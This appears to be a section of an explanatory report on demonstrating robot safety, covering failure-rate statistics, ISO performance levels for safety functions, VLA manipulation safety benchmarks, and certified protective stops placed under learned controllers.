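If a robot breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=300$, this is about 4.9%. A robot with a violation rate of 1% or more would therefore seldom complete 300 runs without a violation, so a tester who observes this can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of violation-free runs gives a quick approximation of this 95% limit. If one violation occurs, the tester needs about 470 runs to support the same 1% limit.

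Most robot experiments are much smaller. With the infrared camera, the filter saved the wax in all 20 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. LatentCBF spilled no sweets in 60 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. Both experiments are still good evidence that the method beat its alternative, because comparing two methods takes far fewer runs than proving that a failure rate is low.

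The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble later use and don't share a common cause of failure. If 300 runs consist of 30 repetitions in each of 10 kitchens, and the robot always fails in certain kitchens, the tester has only 10 observations, and the upper limit on the share of kitchens where it fails is about 26%. Retesting also makes a lucky pass more likely. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test, but if its developers run the test up to ten times, making ineffective changes in between, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%.

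For a robot that works continuously, a failure rate per hour is more useful. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours therefore requires about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot running continuously, or 125 days for a thousand. 300 clean runs of one minute each total five hours and show only that the rate is below 0.6 per hour, with the same confidence.

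Hobbs and colleagues mention an even stricter requirement from commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means a probability of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. If the developers retrain the policy, the count restarts from zero because the retrained policy is a new one.

### The reliability that standards ask for

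ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. It assigns each function one of five performance levels based on how often the function fails dangerously per hour. A *dangerous failure* is one that could prevent the function from protecting people, such as a fault that stops a light curtain from halting an arm, even if nobody is injured. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the numerical ranges. The table's last column shows how much failure-free operation would support each upper limit with 95% confidence.

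| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1 million |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |

The level a robot needs depends on the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, whose author takes part in ISO's robotics committee, the old editions of ISO 10218 required safety-related control functions to meet level d and use a Category 3 architecture, in which a single fault must not disable the function. The 2025 edition has largely dropped this rule, and Part 2 now lists a default level for almost every function. The default is level d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a person sets off a safety device, and for the function that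 limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. An emergency stop has a default of level c. A designer may choose a different level but must justify it with a more detailed risk assessment.

Very weak robots, called Class I, usually need only level b. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives their limits as 10 kg, 50 N and 250 mm/s. The requirement for duplicate hardware has also become more flexible. KEBA, a control manufacturer, explains in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* that Category 3 is no longer mandatory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough, which could allow single-channel safety systems. But the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, whereas the 2011 edition required just a few, according to *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot manufacturer's article in Machine Design.

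In the European Union, following the two parts has created a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, but the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive in January 2027.

Manufacturers calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, how well the system detects its own faults, and how likely one cause is to disable several components at once, rather than by running a machine for three million hours. For example, suppose a stop has two channels, either of which can halt the robot, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the system checks itself every hour, the two channels will almost never fail separately within the same hour. If 2% of failures disable both channels together, the rate is $0.02\times10^{-5}=2\times10^{-7}$ per hour, which meets level d.

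This calculation is much harder to apply to a neural network. If a network fails to recognise a person in a dark coat, a second copy of it will miss that person too. Two different networks may also share the mistake if they trained on similar images. If half of their dangerous errors coincided, the rate in the example would be $5\times10^{-6}$ per hour, which is only level b. The engineer would first have to show that each network makes a dangerous error only once in 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous error. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has a new chapter on software safety, but machine learning does not appear in its table of contents.

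These levels apply to safety functions, not to the task policy. A learned policy may drop a part every hour without affecting the levels. But if the protective stop relies on a network to detect people, that network is part of the safety function.

### What shared benchmarks measure

Robot researchers compare methods on shared benchmarks, which are much less demanding than these standards. Brunke and colleagues published safe-control-gym with their 2021 review so that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers could test their methods on the same simulated problems. They considered realistic physics necessary for a fair comparison. Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, measures reward and accumulated cost. SafeDreamer's nearly zero cost there is a strong average result, but it can't show that a limit holds at every step.

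More recent suites test VLA models on manipulation. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added safety checks to two existing benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), without changing the tasks. A run counts as unsafe if, for instance,

- a contact force exceeds 200 N;
- an object that isn't part of the task moves more than 5 mm;
- a carried object tilts more than 15°;
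- an object slips 2 cm in the gripper.

The checks depend on the task, so a robot that has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack doesn't lose points for tilting it.

Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs on average, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one rule, depending on the policy. A more capable policy wasn't necessarily safer. GR00T-N1.7's success rate on the tabletop tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but 72.0% of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

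These figures seem to conflict with *VLSA*, which added its own obstacles because objects in the original LIBERO tasks rarely collide with the arm. The results probably differ because the two papers define safety differently. *VLSA* counts collisions with obstacles, while Fan and colleagues also count hard contact with furniture, small disturbances and careless handling. For example, they classify a run as unsafe if it moves a salt shaker by 6 mm, which few people would object to.

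Fan and colleagues also score the depth of the worst violation to separate such cases from serious ones. The score is 0 at the limit and reaches 1 at a more severe value, usually twice the limit. A contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1. For forces, they took the factor of two from ISO's limits on contact with people and applied it to contact with furniture and objects. They describe it as a heuristic and say that their thresholds are not certification limits.

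Fan and colleagues also used the benchmark's safety labels to train $\pi_{0.5}$ to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones, which raised the share of safe runs on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.

Other suites cover different hazards. According to Fan and colleagues' comparison, OopsieVerse simulates mechanical, heat and liquid damage, and SoftVTBench tests soft objects. *SafeStage* (2026) tests four pretrained policies, with and without safety instructions in the prompt, for violations before, during and after the manipulation itself. These could include a cup left on the edge of a table once the task is complete.

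Fan and colleagues' scenes contain no people, and their checks don't cover heat or real spills. Their main results come from simulation, though a small trial on a real arm also found unsafe successes. Each tabletop policy was run 800 times, so even a policy with no violations could only be shown to have a violation rate below about 0.4% per run. A benchmark of this size is useful for comparing policies and finding faults, but it can't show that a policy is ready to work unsupervised beside people.

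### A learned controller under a simple stop

Industrial engineers can avoid having to prove a learned controller safe by adding a simple, certified stop that can override it. The 2025 standard requires a protective stop whether or not the controller is learned. The stop might use a laser scanner that cuts power to the arm when anything comes within a fixed distance. Its designers can analyse the scanner, wiring and brakes without knowing how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues see this separation as a near-term route to certification.

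The F-16 rescue described earlier is strong evidence that an automatic backup can work outside the laboratory. But the nominal controller was a person, and a neural network may get an aircraft into trouble in other ways. Hobbs and colleagues list many other applications, including road vehicles, walking robots and manipulator arms. They caution that such a backup is meant to add confidence, and that engineers still need some confidence in the controller it corrects.

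They write that separating safety from performance lets a designer sidestep the usual trade-off between the two. This seems too optimistic for a simple stop. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 1 m/s had to stay 1.05 metres from a person. If someone is closer than that for 20% of the working day, an arm that can only stop loses 20% of its output. With a certified reduced speed of 250 mm/s, the minimum distance falls to about 0.47 metres. If the person stays between those two distances, the arm can keep working at a quarter of its speed, and the loss falls to about 15%. (These figures assume that output depends only on speed.)

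The stop also wastes time because a scanner can't distinguish a person from a trolley and halts the arm for both. A camera and a neural network could distinguish them. If the network only slows the arm before the person reaches the scanner's boundary, its mistakes waste time, since the scanner still stops the arm. If the network can override the scanner after classifying a person as a trolley, its mistakes can injure somebody, so it has to meet the reliability level of the stop.

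A scanner doesn't protect the laptop on the desk, because it can't detect what the arm is carrying. For rules that depend on this information, the designer has to rely on learned perception and a semantic or latent filter. The evidence for these methods so far comes from tens or hundreds of runs.
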